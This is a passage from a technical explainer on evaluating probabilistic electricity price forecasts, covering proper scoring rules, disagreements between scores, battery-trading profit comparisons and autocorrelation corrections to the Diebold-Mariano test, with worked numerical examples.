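$$\text{VS}_p(F, \mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i,j} \Big(|y_i - y_j|^p - E\,|X_i - X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

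The exponent $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. With $p = 0.5$, A scores 0 in the example and B scores 20. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only differences between hours. A forecaster who is 50 EUR/MWh too high in every hour gets the same score as one who is right, so the variogram score should be used alongside another score.

Simon Hirsch and Florian Ziel observed the same pattern on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023 in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*. They gave one model two versions with exactly the same distribution for each hour. One version treated the hours as independent and the other used correlations estimated from past data:

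| Treatment of the hours | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score ($p$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.769 | 65.028 | 3.273 |
| Estimated correlations | 10.769 | 62.730 | 2.595 |

Modelling the dependence lowers the energy score by 3.5% and the variogram score by 21%. The DM statistic also depends on how steady the improvement is from day to day, so the variogram score would not necessarily give the larger statistic.

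Researchers usually estimate the energy score from simulated paths. The standard formula compares every path with every path, including itself, which makes the spread term too small and the loss too high. For a single price and a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 15, the loss is too high by 0.85 on average with 10 draws and by less than 0.01 with 1,000. A forecaster who supplies 10 draws would therefore look worse than one who supplies 1,000 from the same distribution. Schlegel recommends a corrected version that leaves out the comparisons of a path with itself.

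### Two proper scores, two winners

Under a proper score, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. But if none of the forecasts matches the true distribution, two proper scores can rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose two forecasters each repeat one forecast for ten days. Both forecast a normal distribution with mean 50, but the first uses a standard deviation of 5 and the second uses 15. The price is 50 on nine days and 80 on the tenth.

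| | Narrow forecast (sd 5) | Wide forecast (sd 15) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, price 50 | 1.17 | 3.51 |
| CRPS, price 80 | 27.18 | 21.79 |
| **Mean CRPS** | **3.77** | **5.33** |
| Log score, price 50 | 2.53 | 3.63 |
| Log score, price 80 | 20.53 | 5.63 |
| **Mean log score** | **4.33** | **3.83** |

The narrow forecast scores better on the CRPS, and the wide one scores better on the log score. The DM statistic, calculated from the narrow forecast's loss minus the wide forecast's loss, is -2.14 for the CRPS and +0.33 for the log score.

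More data would not resolve the disagreement. If the ten-day pattern repeated 36 times, giving 360 days, and the days were treated as uncorrelated, both statistics would be six times as large, at -12.8 for the CRPS and +1.98 for the log score. Both tests would then be significant at the 5% level, in opposite directions. Neither would be wrong, because they test different hypotheses.

The difference comes from the spike. When a price is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so the spike adds only 5.4 more to the narrow forecast's loss than to the wide one's. The narrow forecast's advantage on the nine calm days easily makes up for that. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance in standard deviations. The spike is six standard deviations from the narrow forecast's mean, which adds $6^2/2 = 18$ to its loss, compared with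 $2^2/2 = 2$ for the wide forecast. In this example, the narrow forecast wins on the log score only if spikes occur on fewer than about 7% of days, while on the CRPS it wins up to about 30%.

Spikes are not essential, though. Suppose that prices really are normal with a standard deviation of 10, and that the forecasters all have the right mean but different standard deviations. The expected losses are:

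| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.10 | 4.53 |
| 10 (correct) | 5.64 | 3.72 |
| 20 | 6.56 | 4.04 |

Both scores rank the correct forecast first, as strictly proper scores must. But the CRPS ranks the forecast with half the correct width above the one with twice the correct width, and the log score does the reverse. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) likewise finds that the log score favours forecasts that overstate uncertainty over those that understate it. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also uses normally distributed outcomes to show that strictly proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasts.

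Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all suitable loss functions rank forecasts the same way under three conditions: every forecaster uses a correctly specified model, the models have no estimation error, and the forecasters' information is nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. If any condition fails, the ranking generally depends on the loss function. Electricity price models fail at least one, because researchers estimate them from a limited history, and most also simplify how prices behave.

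Such a reversal occurs in a study of Spanish prices. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, forecast three years of prices with several distributions. One was the normal, and another was a Johnson's SU distribution with constant skewness and tail weight. Their average pinball losses in the upper tail were:

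| Quantile level | Normal | Johnson's SU |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.41 | 3.85 |
| 99% | 1.55 | 1.38 |

The normal distribution was better at the 95% level and Johnson's SU at the 99% level, with a DM test p-value of 0.000 in both cases. These tests pool the 24 hours and don't correct for autocorrelation, so they probably overstate the evidence. The reversal is still plausible, because a distribution can be too wide or too narrow at one level and about right further out. Someone who saw the test at only one level would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

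Because the ranking of forecasters can depend on the loss, a researcher who tries several losses and reports the most convenient one can make a weak forecaster look strong. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) therefore recommends fixing the loss before looking at the data and telling the competing forecasters what it will be. If the user knows what forecast errors cost them, the loss should reflect those costs. Otherwise the choice is partly a matter of judgment, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) accepts as unavoidable because the score determines which of two imperfect forecasts is preferable.

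The CRPS is a reasonable default for most comparisons of hourly distributions. For joint forecasts, the energy score should be reported as well. Where densities exist, adding the log score shows whether the result depends on how heavily the loss penalizes outcomes forecast as unlikely.

### Scores for price spikes

Many users of price forecasts care most about spikes. However, comparing losses only on days when a spike occurred, to find out who forecasts spikes best, makes even a strictly proper loss improper.

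In the ten-day example, only the day with a price of 80 would count. A third forecaster who predicted a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 5 every day would have a CRPS of 1.17 on that day and beat both of the others by a wide margin. Over all ten days, the same forecaster's mean CRPS is 24.6, which is very poor. *Forecaster's Dilemma* warns that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". False alarms are not penalized, since the days on which they happen are not in the sample. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that the selection makes honest forecasters look bad, because even a well-calibrated forecast will seem to have underestimated the extremes.

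The reason is visible in a short calculation. Let $g$ be the true density of the price, and multiply a proper loss by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the actual price. The expected weighted loss is

$$E\,[w(Y)\,S(F, Y)] = \int w(y)\,g(y)\,S(F, y)\,dy$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected loss if prices had a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ instead of $g(y)$. The best forecast is therefore the distribution with that reweighted density. If the weight is 1 above 200 EUR/MWh and 0 below, the best forecast is the distribution of prices given that the price exceeds 200 EUR/MWh, even when the forecaster thinks such a price is very unlikely. Dividing each day's loss by that day's average price has the same flaw, because it gives more weight to days with low prices.

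A researcher can validly restrict the test to days selected using information available before the auction, such as days with a low wind forecast. An honest forecaster has already taken that information into account, so the selection gives them no reason to change the forecast.

Another solution is to put the weight on the price thresholds inside the CRPS, where it doesn't depend on the outcome:

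$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,w(z)\,dz$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper for any nonnegative weight function. Setting $w(z)$ to 1 above a chosen price and 0 below it scores only the forecast probabilities for high prices. Every day still contributes to the score, including days when the forecaster predicted a spike that did not occur.

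With a threshold of 70 in the ten-day example, the weighted scores are as follows:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Price 50 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Price 80 | 10.00 | 9.01 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The wide forecast now scores better, although it scored worse on the ordinary CRPS. On the nine calm days, its loss is slightly higher because it assigned some probability to a spike.

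The example also shows two weaknesses of weighted scores. Almost the whole difference comes from one day, so a DM test on a year of such losses may depend mostly on a few price spikes. The result will often be insignificant, and the normal approximation will be less reliable. With a weight of zero below the threshold, the score is also no longer strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only there get the same score. It therefore makes sense to report the ordinary CRPS as well, and to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

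### Scores and trading profits

None of these losses is measured in money, so several studies have tried to measure the forecasts' monetary value by simulating a battery that trades on them. In the usual strategy, the battery buys in the hour with the lowest median forecast and sells in the hour with the highest. To limit risk, it sets a maximum buying price at an upper quantile of the forecast for the cheap hour and a minimum selling price at a lower quantile for the expensive hour.

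Nitka and Weron asked whether a lower CRPS leads to higher profits. They combined forecasts of German prices from twelve existing models, eight of them DDNNs, in two ways. One gave all the models equal weight. The other, CRPS learning, kept updating the weights, separately for each quantile, to minimize the CRPS. The test period was 554 days, from June 2019 to the end of 2020.

CRPS learning produced the most accurate combination, and DM tests found it significantly better than every competitor, but it earned less than its equally weighted counterpart. In most of the other comparisons, too, CRPS learning improved accuracy but not profits. The authors think this is probably because equal weights did better at the lowest few percentiles, which mattered during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the CRPS averages over all quantiles, a forecast can score well overall and still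 be weak at the quantiles a strategy uses.

Combinations of DDNNs based on Johnson's SU distribution did generally have both a lower CRPS and higher profits than those based on the normal distribution. The study reports no significance tests for the profits, so some of the smaller disagreements between scores and profits may be due to chance.

Its profit percentages are also easy to misread, because the scale apparently runs from the worst possible result, a loss of 21,425 euros, to the 13,587 euros that perfect foresight would have earned. The best combination scored 96% and the worst 80%. Buying at hour 3 and selling at hour 19 every day, a rule chosen with hindsight, made 8,048 euros, which is 84% on this scale but only 59% of the profit from perfect foresight.

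Serafin and Uniejewski looked for the score that best picks out profitable forecasts. They used nine probabilistic models for German prices, all built on the same point forecast. Each day they selected the model with the best recent record on one of six measures and used its forecast to trade the next day. Four of the measures were pinball losses: one averaged over all hours and quantiles, and three covered only the quantiles used for buying, for selling or for both. The other two measured coverage, which is how often prices were inside the forecast intervals.

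Coverage in the trading hours gave the highest profit per MWh at almost every interval width. The general average did best among the pinball losses. The versions tailored to the trades may have done worse because they rely on only one or two losses a day, which makes a recent average very noisy.

The definition of the coverage measure helps explain its success. It equals 1 on exactly those days when the market would have accepted both the buy and the sell order, so it comes close to measuring the strategy's success. Coverage is not a proper score for the forecast distribution, and very wide intervals would always achieve full coverage. The study reports no significance tests, and its results concern profit per MWh, not total profit.

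Hirsch and Ziel argue that the problem lies in the trading strategy. If the strategy trades only when the market accepts both orders, its expected profit is the probability of acceptance times the average profit of an accepted trade. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty raises the limit for buying and lowers the limit for selling. The market then accepts more trades, but they are less profitable on average. Depending on the prices, expected profit can rise, so an overdispersed forecast (one that is too wide) may earn more than the true distribution.

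A calculation with independent normal prices shows how this happens. Suppose the price has a mean of 50 in the cheap hour and 100 in the expensive hour, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the battery has no losses. The trader uses the 90% quantile as the limit for buying and the 10% quantile as the limit for selling:

| Forecast standard deviation | Limits (buy, sell) | Chance that both orders succeed | Average profit per accepted trade | Expected profit per day |
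|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 62.8, 87.2 | 81% | 53.9 | 43.7 |
| 20 | 75.6, 74.4 | 99% | 50.3 | 49.8 |

The false forecast earns 14% more. With such a large gap between the two hours, nearly every trade is profitable, so most of the trades that the honest limits prevent would have made money. When the gap is small and prices are volatile, a wider forecast can let in too many losing trades and reduce the profit, as Hirsch and Ziel show in simulations. A profit ranking therefore depends on how a forecast's errors interact with the strategy and the market, and doesn't reliably put the more accurate forecast first.

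Better strategies help only partly. Hirsch and Ziel also optimized the battery's schedule on complete simulated days, which takes the dependence between hours into account. But if a battery can charge and discharge fully within an hour and its owner wants the highest expected profit from one trade a day, the forecast only affects which two hours the owner chooses. It can be badly wrong about the other 22 hours, or about the uncertainty in all 24, and still lead to the same profit as the true distribution. In a DM test on profits, the differential would be zero on every day when two forecasters chose the same hours.

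In the German data, the models with the best CRPS also earned the most when the battery was scheduled to maximize expected profit. When it was scheduled to limit the worst losses instead, a LEAR model with resampled past errors earned the most under the two more cautious settings, despite a CRPS about 25% higher. The extra profit came with risk that the model had underestimated. Its daily results fell below its forecast worst-case level about 20 percentage points more often than they should have. A risk-averse trader would therefore not want to choose a forecast on profit alone.

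A DM test can use negative profit as its loss, which may be the most relevant comparison for a trader with a fixed battery and strategy. However, the result applies only to that battery and strategy, and a forecast that does well for a one-hour battery may do badly for a four-hour one. Hirsch and Ziel recommend evaluating profits in addition to proper scores and direct checks on the quality of the decisions.

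## Autocorrelation and the standard error

The standard error in the ten-day example is correct only if the loss differentials of different days are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, each day partly repeats the information in earlier days, so the average is less precise than it would be over the same number of uncorrelated days. Ignoring this correlation makes the standard error too small and the DM statistic too large. The same problem arises within a day, where it is usually worse.

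### Where the correlation comes from

All 24 forecasts for a day rely on the same wind forecast. If model A relies on it more heavily than model B, A will tend to have larger losses than B in most hours of a day when the wind forecast is badly wrong. The loss differentials for those hours are therefore positively correlated.

Correlation between days has several causes. A windless spell can last most of a week, and a model that handles it poorly will forecast badly on each day of the spell. LEAR uses the prices of one, two, three and seven days earlier as inputs, so an extreme price on a Tuesday can distort its forecasts for the next three days and the following Tuesday. One model may also be systematically worse than the other at weekends.

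Loss differentials may be autocorrelated even if the forecast errors are not. In turbulent periods, large errors tend to follow large errors, whatever their sign, and the loss depends on the size of the error. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that this volatility clustering adds autocorrelation to the differential.

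When the test uses the ordinary standard deviation, it needs uncorrelated loss differentials, and a day-ahead horizon does not guarantee them. Grothe and colleagues give this horizon as their reason for using the ordinary standard deviation. This common argument relies on the fact that optimal forecasts made one step ahead have unpredictable errors, and day-ahead forecasts are one step ahead when the step is a day. That fact does not establish that the loss differentials between real forecasts are uncorrelated.

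### Pooling the hours

A year has 8,760 hours, and it is tempting to treat them as 8,760 observations. To see what happens, suppose that every hourly differential has variance $\sigma^2$, that any two hours of the same day have correlation $r$, and that different days are uncorrelated. The variance of one day's average is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24} d_{t,h}\right) = \frac{24\,\sigma^2 + 24 \cdot 23\,r\sigma^2}{24^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{24}\,(1 + 23r)$$

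The numerator has 24 variances and 24 × 23 covariances. A test that treats the hours as independent leaves out the covariances and uses $\sigma^2/24$. This makes the standard error too small, and the DM statistic too large, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+23r}$. For a market with 96 prices a day, the factor is $\sqrt{1+95r}$.

| Correlation within the day | Inflation, 24 prices | False alarms at the 5% level | Inflation, 96 prices | False alarms at the 5% level |
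|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 28% | 3.2 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 49% | 5.4 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 61% | 7.6 | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.3, two equally good forecasters would appear significantly different about half the time if the hours were treated as independent. The 24 hours contain only as much information as about three independent ones (24/7.9). Splitting them into 96 quarter-hours with the same correlation raises this only to 3.3, so the extra prices add almost no evidence but make the error from assuming independence much worse. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* averages the quarter-hourly prices since October 2025 back to hourly ones, so it still uses 24 prices a day.

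The number of forecasts can be a misleading measure of sample size. Ning and Zhu (2026) evaluated 527,040 forecasts of Australian five-minute prices in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, but used the day as the unit of observation because the forecasts covered only 61 days.

A standard error that allows for autocorrelation does not easily fix the pooled test. One common rule sets the number of lags to the fourth root of the number of observations, which gives 9 lags for a year of hourly data, too few to cover a 24-hour day. With a within-day correlation of 0.3, the test statistic would still be too large by a factor of about 1.5.

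A more basic objection concerns covariance stationarity, which requires the covariance between two observations to depend only on the distance between them. The hours 10:00 and 11:00 belong to the same auction, while 23:00 and midnight, also one hour apart, belong to different auctions, with a day's new information in between. Lago and colleagues therefore warn that hourly differentials may fail this condition, and recommend either the daily or the hour-by-hour version of the test.

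### One test per day or 24 tests

The daily version needs no separate correction for the correlation between hours. A day on which A has the larger loss in most hours produces a large daily differential, so the variance of the daily differentials already reflects the correlation. The test produces one result for the whole day, which is easy to print in a matrix.

Researchers using the hour-by-hour version usually report the number of hours in which one forecaster is significantly better. Unlike the daily version, the hour-by-hour version can identify the hours in which a forecaster has an advantage.

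The hourly and daily tests can disagree in both directions. Suppose A has the same small advantage in all 24 hours, each hour's statistic is -1.5, and the correlation between hours within a day is 0.3. None of the hourly tests is significant, but averaging over the day removes some of the noise, so the daily statistic is $\sqrt{24/7.9} = 1.74$ times the hourly one, or -2.6. If instead A is better at night and B is better in the evening peak, several hourly tests may be significant while the daily differential averages close to zero.

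Differences of this kind do occur. Gianfreda, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2019), in *Comparing the Forecasting Performances of Linear Models for Electricity Prices*, summarize Ziel and Weron's 2018 comparison of 58 models across 12 markets. Some of the models treated the day's prices as a vector (multivariate) and others as a single hourly series (univariate). Neither type was better everywhere. In Spain the multivariate models often did better in the morning, while in Germany and Denmark the univariate ones often did better late in the evening and at night. (These labels describe the models. Confusingly, the literature also uses "univariate" and "multivariate" for the two versions of the DM test.)

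*Electricity Price Forecasting* reports only daily tests for two reasons. Different models can perform best at different hours, so there may be no single best model to name, and running many tests simultaneously produces more false positives. But hourly results may be more useful to a trader who mostly cares about the evening peak.

Hour-by-hour tests remove the correlation within a day, but not the correlation between days. The differential at 18:00 today may well be correlated with the one at 18:00 yesterday, so each of the 24 tests needs the same care with its standard error as the daily test. The tests are also correlated with each other. If A is significantly better in eight neighbouring hours, the same few days may be responsible for all eight results.

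### How to combine the hours of a day

The daily loss that Lago and colleagues define for point forecasts is a norm of the day's 24 errors:

$$L_t = \left(\sum_{h=1}^{24} |\varepsilon_{t,h}|^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

With $p=1$, the daily loss is the sum of the absolute errors, so the forecaster with the lower mean absolute error also has the lower average daily loss. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of squared errors, which gives more weight to large errors.

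Suppose A is wrong by 5 EUR/MWh in every hour, while B is right in 23 hours and wrong by 60 EUR/MWh in the remaining hour. With $p=1$, the daily losses are 120 for A and 60 for B. With $p=2$, they are 24.5 and 60, so A now has the lower loss.

Because of the square root, the $p=2$ version doesn't always agree with the root mean squared error either. If A's daily losses are 10 and 10 and B's are 4 and 15, B has the lower mean loss (9.5 against 10) but the higher mean squared loss (120.5 against 100). A study could therefore correctly report both a lower root mean squared error for A and a DM statistic in B's favour.

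For probabilistic forecasts, the safe choice is to average or add the hourly CRPS values, or to use the energy score, which already covers the whole day. A sum of proper scores is proper, but a norm with $p=2$ squares the scores before adding them, which can make the result improper. In the earlier example of a 30% chance of a negative price, squaring the Brier score would give the best expected score to a forecast of 43% instead of 30%.

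*Electricity Price Forecasting* combines the hours differently. According to its formula, it adds up the day's 24 signed errors before taking the absolute value or the square. A forecast that is 20 EUR/MWh too high for twelve hours and 20 too low for the other twelve has a daily loss of zero, whereas the sum of absolute errors would be 480. This loss measures how well a model predicts the day's average price, which matters to someone trading a constant delivery over the whole day, but a battery owner needs the differences between hours. The study's accuracy tables use hourly errors, so they measure something somewhat different from its DM tests.

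### Correlation from day to day

With one loss per day, the remaining problem is correlation between days. Write $\gamma_k$ for the autocovariance at lag $k$, the covariance between differentials $k$ days apart. The variance of the mean over $T$ days is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\gamma_k\right] \approx \frac{\omega^2}{T}, \qquad \omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

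The long-run variance $\omega^2$ equals the ordinary variance $\gamma_0$ if all the other autocovariances are zero, and the simple formula for the standard error is then correct.

The simplest model of persistence is a first-order autoregression, AR(1), in which each day's deviation from the mean is $\varphi$ times the previous day's deviation plus new noise. The autocovariances then shrink geometrically, $\gamma_k = \varphi^k\gamma_0$, and the sum has a closed form:

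$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right) = \gamma_0\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

An uncorrected DM statistic is too large by the square root of the last fraction. The following values hold for long test periods:

| $\varphi$ | Inflation factor | An uncorrected 2.5 should be | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.3 | 0.73 | 3.41 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5% |
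| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.26 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.44 | 26% |

If the AR(1) coefficient between days is 0.3, correcting the standard error reduces a clearly significant test statistic of 2.5 to an insignificant 1.83. Ignoring this autocorrelation triples the rate of false alarms, which is a serious error but a smaller one than pooling the hours. Making both mistakes when the correlation within the day is also 0.3 inflates the statistic by a factor of 3.8.

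A reader can turn the formula around to ask how much autocorrelation a published result could survive. If a study used the ordinary standard deviation, its result stays significant at the 5% level as long as

$$\varphi < \frac{DM^2 - 1.96^2}{DM^2 + 1.96^2}$$

The limit is 0.24 for a statistic of 2.5 and 0.73 for a statistic of 5. In Grothe and colleagues' comparison of filtered and raw errors, the Belgian statistic of 3.29 would remain significant with an autocorrelation coefficient of almost 0.5, but the PJM statistic of -1.99 would not remain significant with a coefficient of 0.02. The paper doesn't report the autocorrelations, so the PJM result is best treated as undecided.

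### The Newey-West estimator step by step

The formula for $\omega^2$ has infinitely many autocovariances, and a year of data can't provide reliable estimates of all of them. An estimator has to cut the sum off somewhere. The Newey-West estimator is the most common of the HAC (heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent) estimators. It includes the first $m$ lags and gives more distant ones less weight:

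$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{k}{m+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d)$$

These linearly declining weights, known as Bartlett weights, ensure that the estimate is never negative.

For the ten-day series with one lag, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of -0.6 from each differential. The deviations are -0.6, 1.0, -0.2, -1.4, 1.2, 0.1, -0.5, 0.9, -0.3 and -0.2.
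2. Square them, add them up and divide by 10. This gives $\hat\gamma_0 = 0.6$, as before.
3. Multiply each deviation by the one from the day before. The nine products add up to -2.79, so $\hat\gamma_1 = -0.279$.
4. With $m=1$, the weight of the first lag is 1 - 1/2 = 0.5. The long-run variance is 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 × (-0.279) = 0.321.
5. Divide by 10 and take the square root. The standard error is 0.179, and the DM statistic is -0.6/0.179 = -3.35.

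The statistic is now further from zero than the original -2.45 because good and bad days for A tended to alternate. When a high value usually follows a low one, the deviations partly cancel, so the mean is more precise than it would be if the days were independent.

The corrected test depends on the order of the days, unlike the uncorrected test. Suppose the same ten values had come in the order -2.0, -1.2, -1.1, -0.9, -0.8, -0.8, -0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, so that A started well and gradually lost its advantage.

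| | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Variance $\hat\gamma_0$ | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Autocovariance $\hat\gamma_1$ | -0.279 | 0.374 |
| Long-run variance, one lag | 0.321 | 0.974 |
| Standard error | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| DM statistic | -3.35 | -1.92 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.0008 | 0.055 |

Neither number is very reliable with only ten days of data. When there is no autocorrelation, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.32 here, so the original series' estimate of -0.47 could easily be due to chance. With 365 days the standard error is 0.05, so a plot of the autocorrelations at lags of up to two or three weeks will show fairly clearly whether any exceed about 0.1 in size.

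### How many lags to use

Too few lags leave out real correlation, but adding too many makes the estimate noisier. The declining weights also shrink the autocovariances that the formula includes, which is a smaller problem. The table shows how the Newey-West correction changes an uncorrected statistic of 2.5, on average, when the differential follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.3 and the test period is very long.

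| Lags | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 30 | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM statistic | 2.50 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.83 |

Most of the correction comes from the first few lags, but whether this result is significant at the 5% level depends on whether four or seven lags are used. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing the number of lags after seeing the results, so it is better to fix the number in advance and show results for a few alternatives.

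Studies use different rules to choose the number of lags. *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* takes the fourth root of $T$, which gives four lags for a year of daily losses. Automatic rules estimate a suitable number from the data, and the comparison of variable selection procedures uses one by Newey and West in the tests that select its variables. *Electricity Price Forecasting* uses seven lags "to account for weekly seasonality".

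Whether seven lags achieve this depends on the kind of weekly pattern. On average, a Newey-West estimate with $m$ lags is roughly equivalent to treating each block of $m+1$ consecutive days as one observation. If A is always better on weekdays and B at weekends, every seven-day block contains the same pattern, so the pattern adds nothing to the uncertainty about the yearly average, but the ordinary variance wrongly counts it as noise.

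Suppose A's loss is 1 lower than B's on weekdays and 1 higher at weekends, plus independent noise with variance 1. The ordinary variance of the loss difference is 1.82, but the correct long-run variance is 1. Including six lags in the variance estimate removes the effect of the weekly pattern completely, while including seven gives an estimate of 1.10. The uncorrected test is too cautious in this case because it uses the larger ordinary variance.

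Seven lags capture much less of a weekly correlation that isn't a fixed pattern. If an unusual price on one Tuesday distorts the forecast for the next, because the model uses the price from a week earlier as an input, the resulting correlation appears in $\hat\gamma_7$. This term has a weight of only 1 - 7/8 = 12.5% with $m=7$, compared with 53% with 14 lags and 68% with 21. A study that expects this kind of correlation should therefore use at least two or three weeks of lags, if the test period is long enough.

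### Negative variances and the small-sample correction

Diebold and Mariano's original estimator also cuts the sum off, but gives every included autocovariance full weight. It uses $h-1$ lags for forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, because the errors of an optimal forecast at that horizon can be correlated over at most $h-1$ steps.

Without declining weights, the variance estimate can be negative. For the ten-day series in its original order, using one lag gives 0.6 - 2 × 0.279 = 0.042 and an implausible DM statistic of -9.3. The second autocovariance is -0.22, so using two lags gives -0.398. The test statistic then can't be computed, because the standard error would be the square root of a negative number. With two lags, Newey-West's declining weights give a positive estimate of 0.081.

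Harvey and colleagues found that negative variance estimates, long considered a rare nuisance, are common when the sample is small and the horizon long. They simulated 10,000 test periods for each of many settings. At six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in about 20% of test periods with 16 forecasts and in over 40% of those with 8, but rarely in those with 64.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and automatically rejects equal accuracy in a two-sided test. Negative estimates were almost as frequent when the forecasters were equally good as when they were not. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would therefore have a true rate of at least 20% or 40%, depending on the setting. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative avoids these false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect.

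This problem is largely absent from day-ahead comparisons. With one loss per day, the horizon is one step, so the original estimator uses no lags and reduces to the ordinary variance. The problem would return if a researcher counted the horizon in hours or compared forecasts several days ahead over a short period.

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction, from 1997, addresses a different weakness. The estimated variance is slightly too small on average in short samples, so the correction shrinks the statistic:

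$$DM^* = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

The small-sample correction also replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. With $h=1$, this gives the ordinary t-test, which barely differs from the uncorrected test over a year of daily losses, whereas an AR(1) coefficient of 0.3 would require reducing the statistic by 27%. A study that mentions the correction but uses the ordinary standard deviation has therefore done almost nothing to account for autocorrelation.

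### Allowing for error in the estimated variance

Comparing a Newey-West statistic with 1.96 treats the long-run variance as known, but the estimate can be quite far off, particularly with many lags, and tends to be too low. Fixed-smoothing methods use larger critical values, which depend on the amount of smoothing relative to the length of the test period.

For the Newey-West estimator with seven lags, an approximation by Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang gives two-sided 5% critical values of about 2.03 for 365 days, 2.14 for 135 days and 2.36 for 61 days. The standard normal value is 1.96, so the adjustment is minor for a full year but substantial for two months.

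Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone combine such critical values with another estimator of the long-run variance. It splits the series of differentials into cycles of different lengths and averages the strength of the $m$ slowest ones:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,e^{-2\pi i jt/T}\right|^2$$

The slow cycles matter because fast fluctuations cancel out in the mean. With 365 days and $m=7$, the cycles range from a full year down to 52 days, so a weekly pattern has almost no influence. Each cycle contributes two independent pieces of information about the variance, so the statistic approximately follows a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For $m=7$, the critical value is 2.14.

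Harvey and colleagues compared this approach with the original estimator, several ways of handling its negative values, and Bartlett weights. They concluded that this approach had the best overall combination of false rejection rates and ability to detect real differences for forecasts several steps ahead, even in very small samples. Their simulations used squared errors and horizons of up to six steps, so they don't directly show how much the approach would improve day-ahead CRPS comparisons over a year. The case for it is strongest when the test period is short and the autocorrelation is noticeable.

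### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial test periods from the real one. Drawing single days at random would destroy the correlation between them, so the block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days. Ning and Zhu used both one-day and seven-day blocks:

1. Choose a random starting day and copy the losses of both models for that day and the next six.
2. Repeat this, and join the blocks until the artificial period is as long as the real one.
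3. Calculate the difference in average loss.
4. Do this 100,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The two models' losses for the same days should be drawn together so that their shared movement cancels. The one-day version ignores autocorrelation, so comparing the two intervals shows how much autocorrelation matters.

Ning and Zhu tested whether information that a language model extracts from news articles improves forecasts of Australian hourly prices. One model, Fields, received counts of the extracted events and statements by category. The reference model received only the number of articles and failed extractions. Over 135 days, the mean absolute error of Fields was 11.4% higher:

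| Method | Result for Fields against the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standard deviation, normal distribution | p = 0.043 |
| Ordinary standard deviation, t distribution | p = 0.045 |
| Newey-West with seven lags | p = 0.159 |
| Bootstrap, one-day blocks | 2.0% to 24.1% higher |
| Bootstrap, seven-day blocks | 0.1% lower to 31.4% higher |

Fields does significantly worse according to the two ordinary p-values, but the difference is no longer significant once the test allows for autocorrelation. The p-values imply that the Newey-West standard error is about 44% larger than the ordinary one. Switching to the t distribution had almost no effect.

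The correlation may come from the study's design, in which each article stays in the input for 72 hours, so an unusual batch of articles affects several forecasts in a row. The largest loss came on 20 July 2026, when the input contained more articles than on any other day. Fields had an average error of 150 Australian dollars per MWh that day, compared with 12.8 for the reference. That day accounts for over a third of the average gap across the 135 days.

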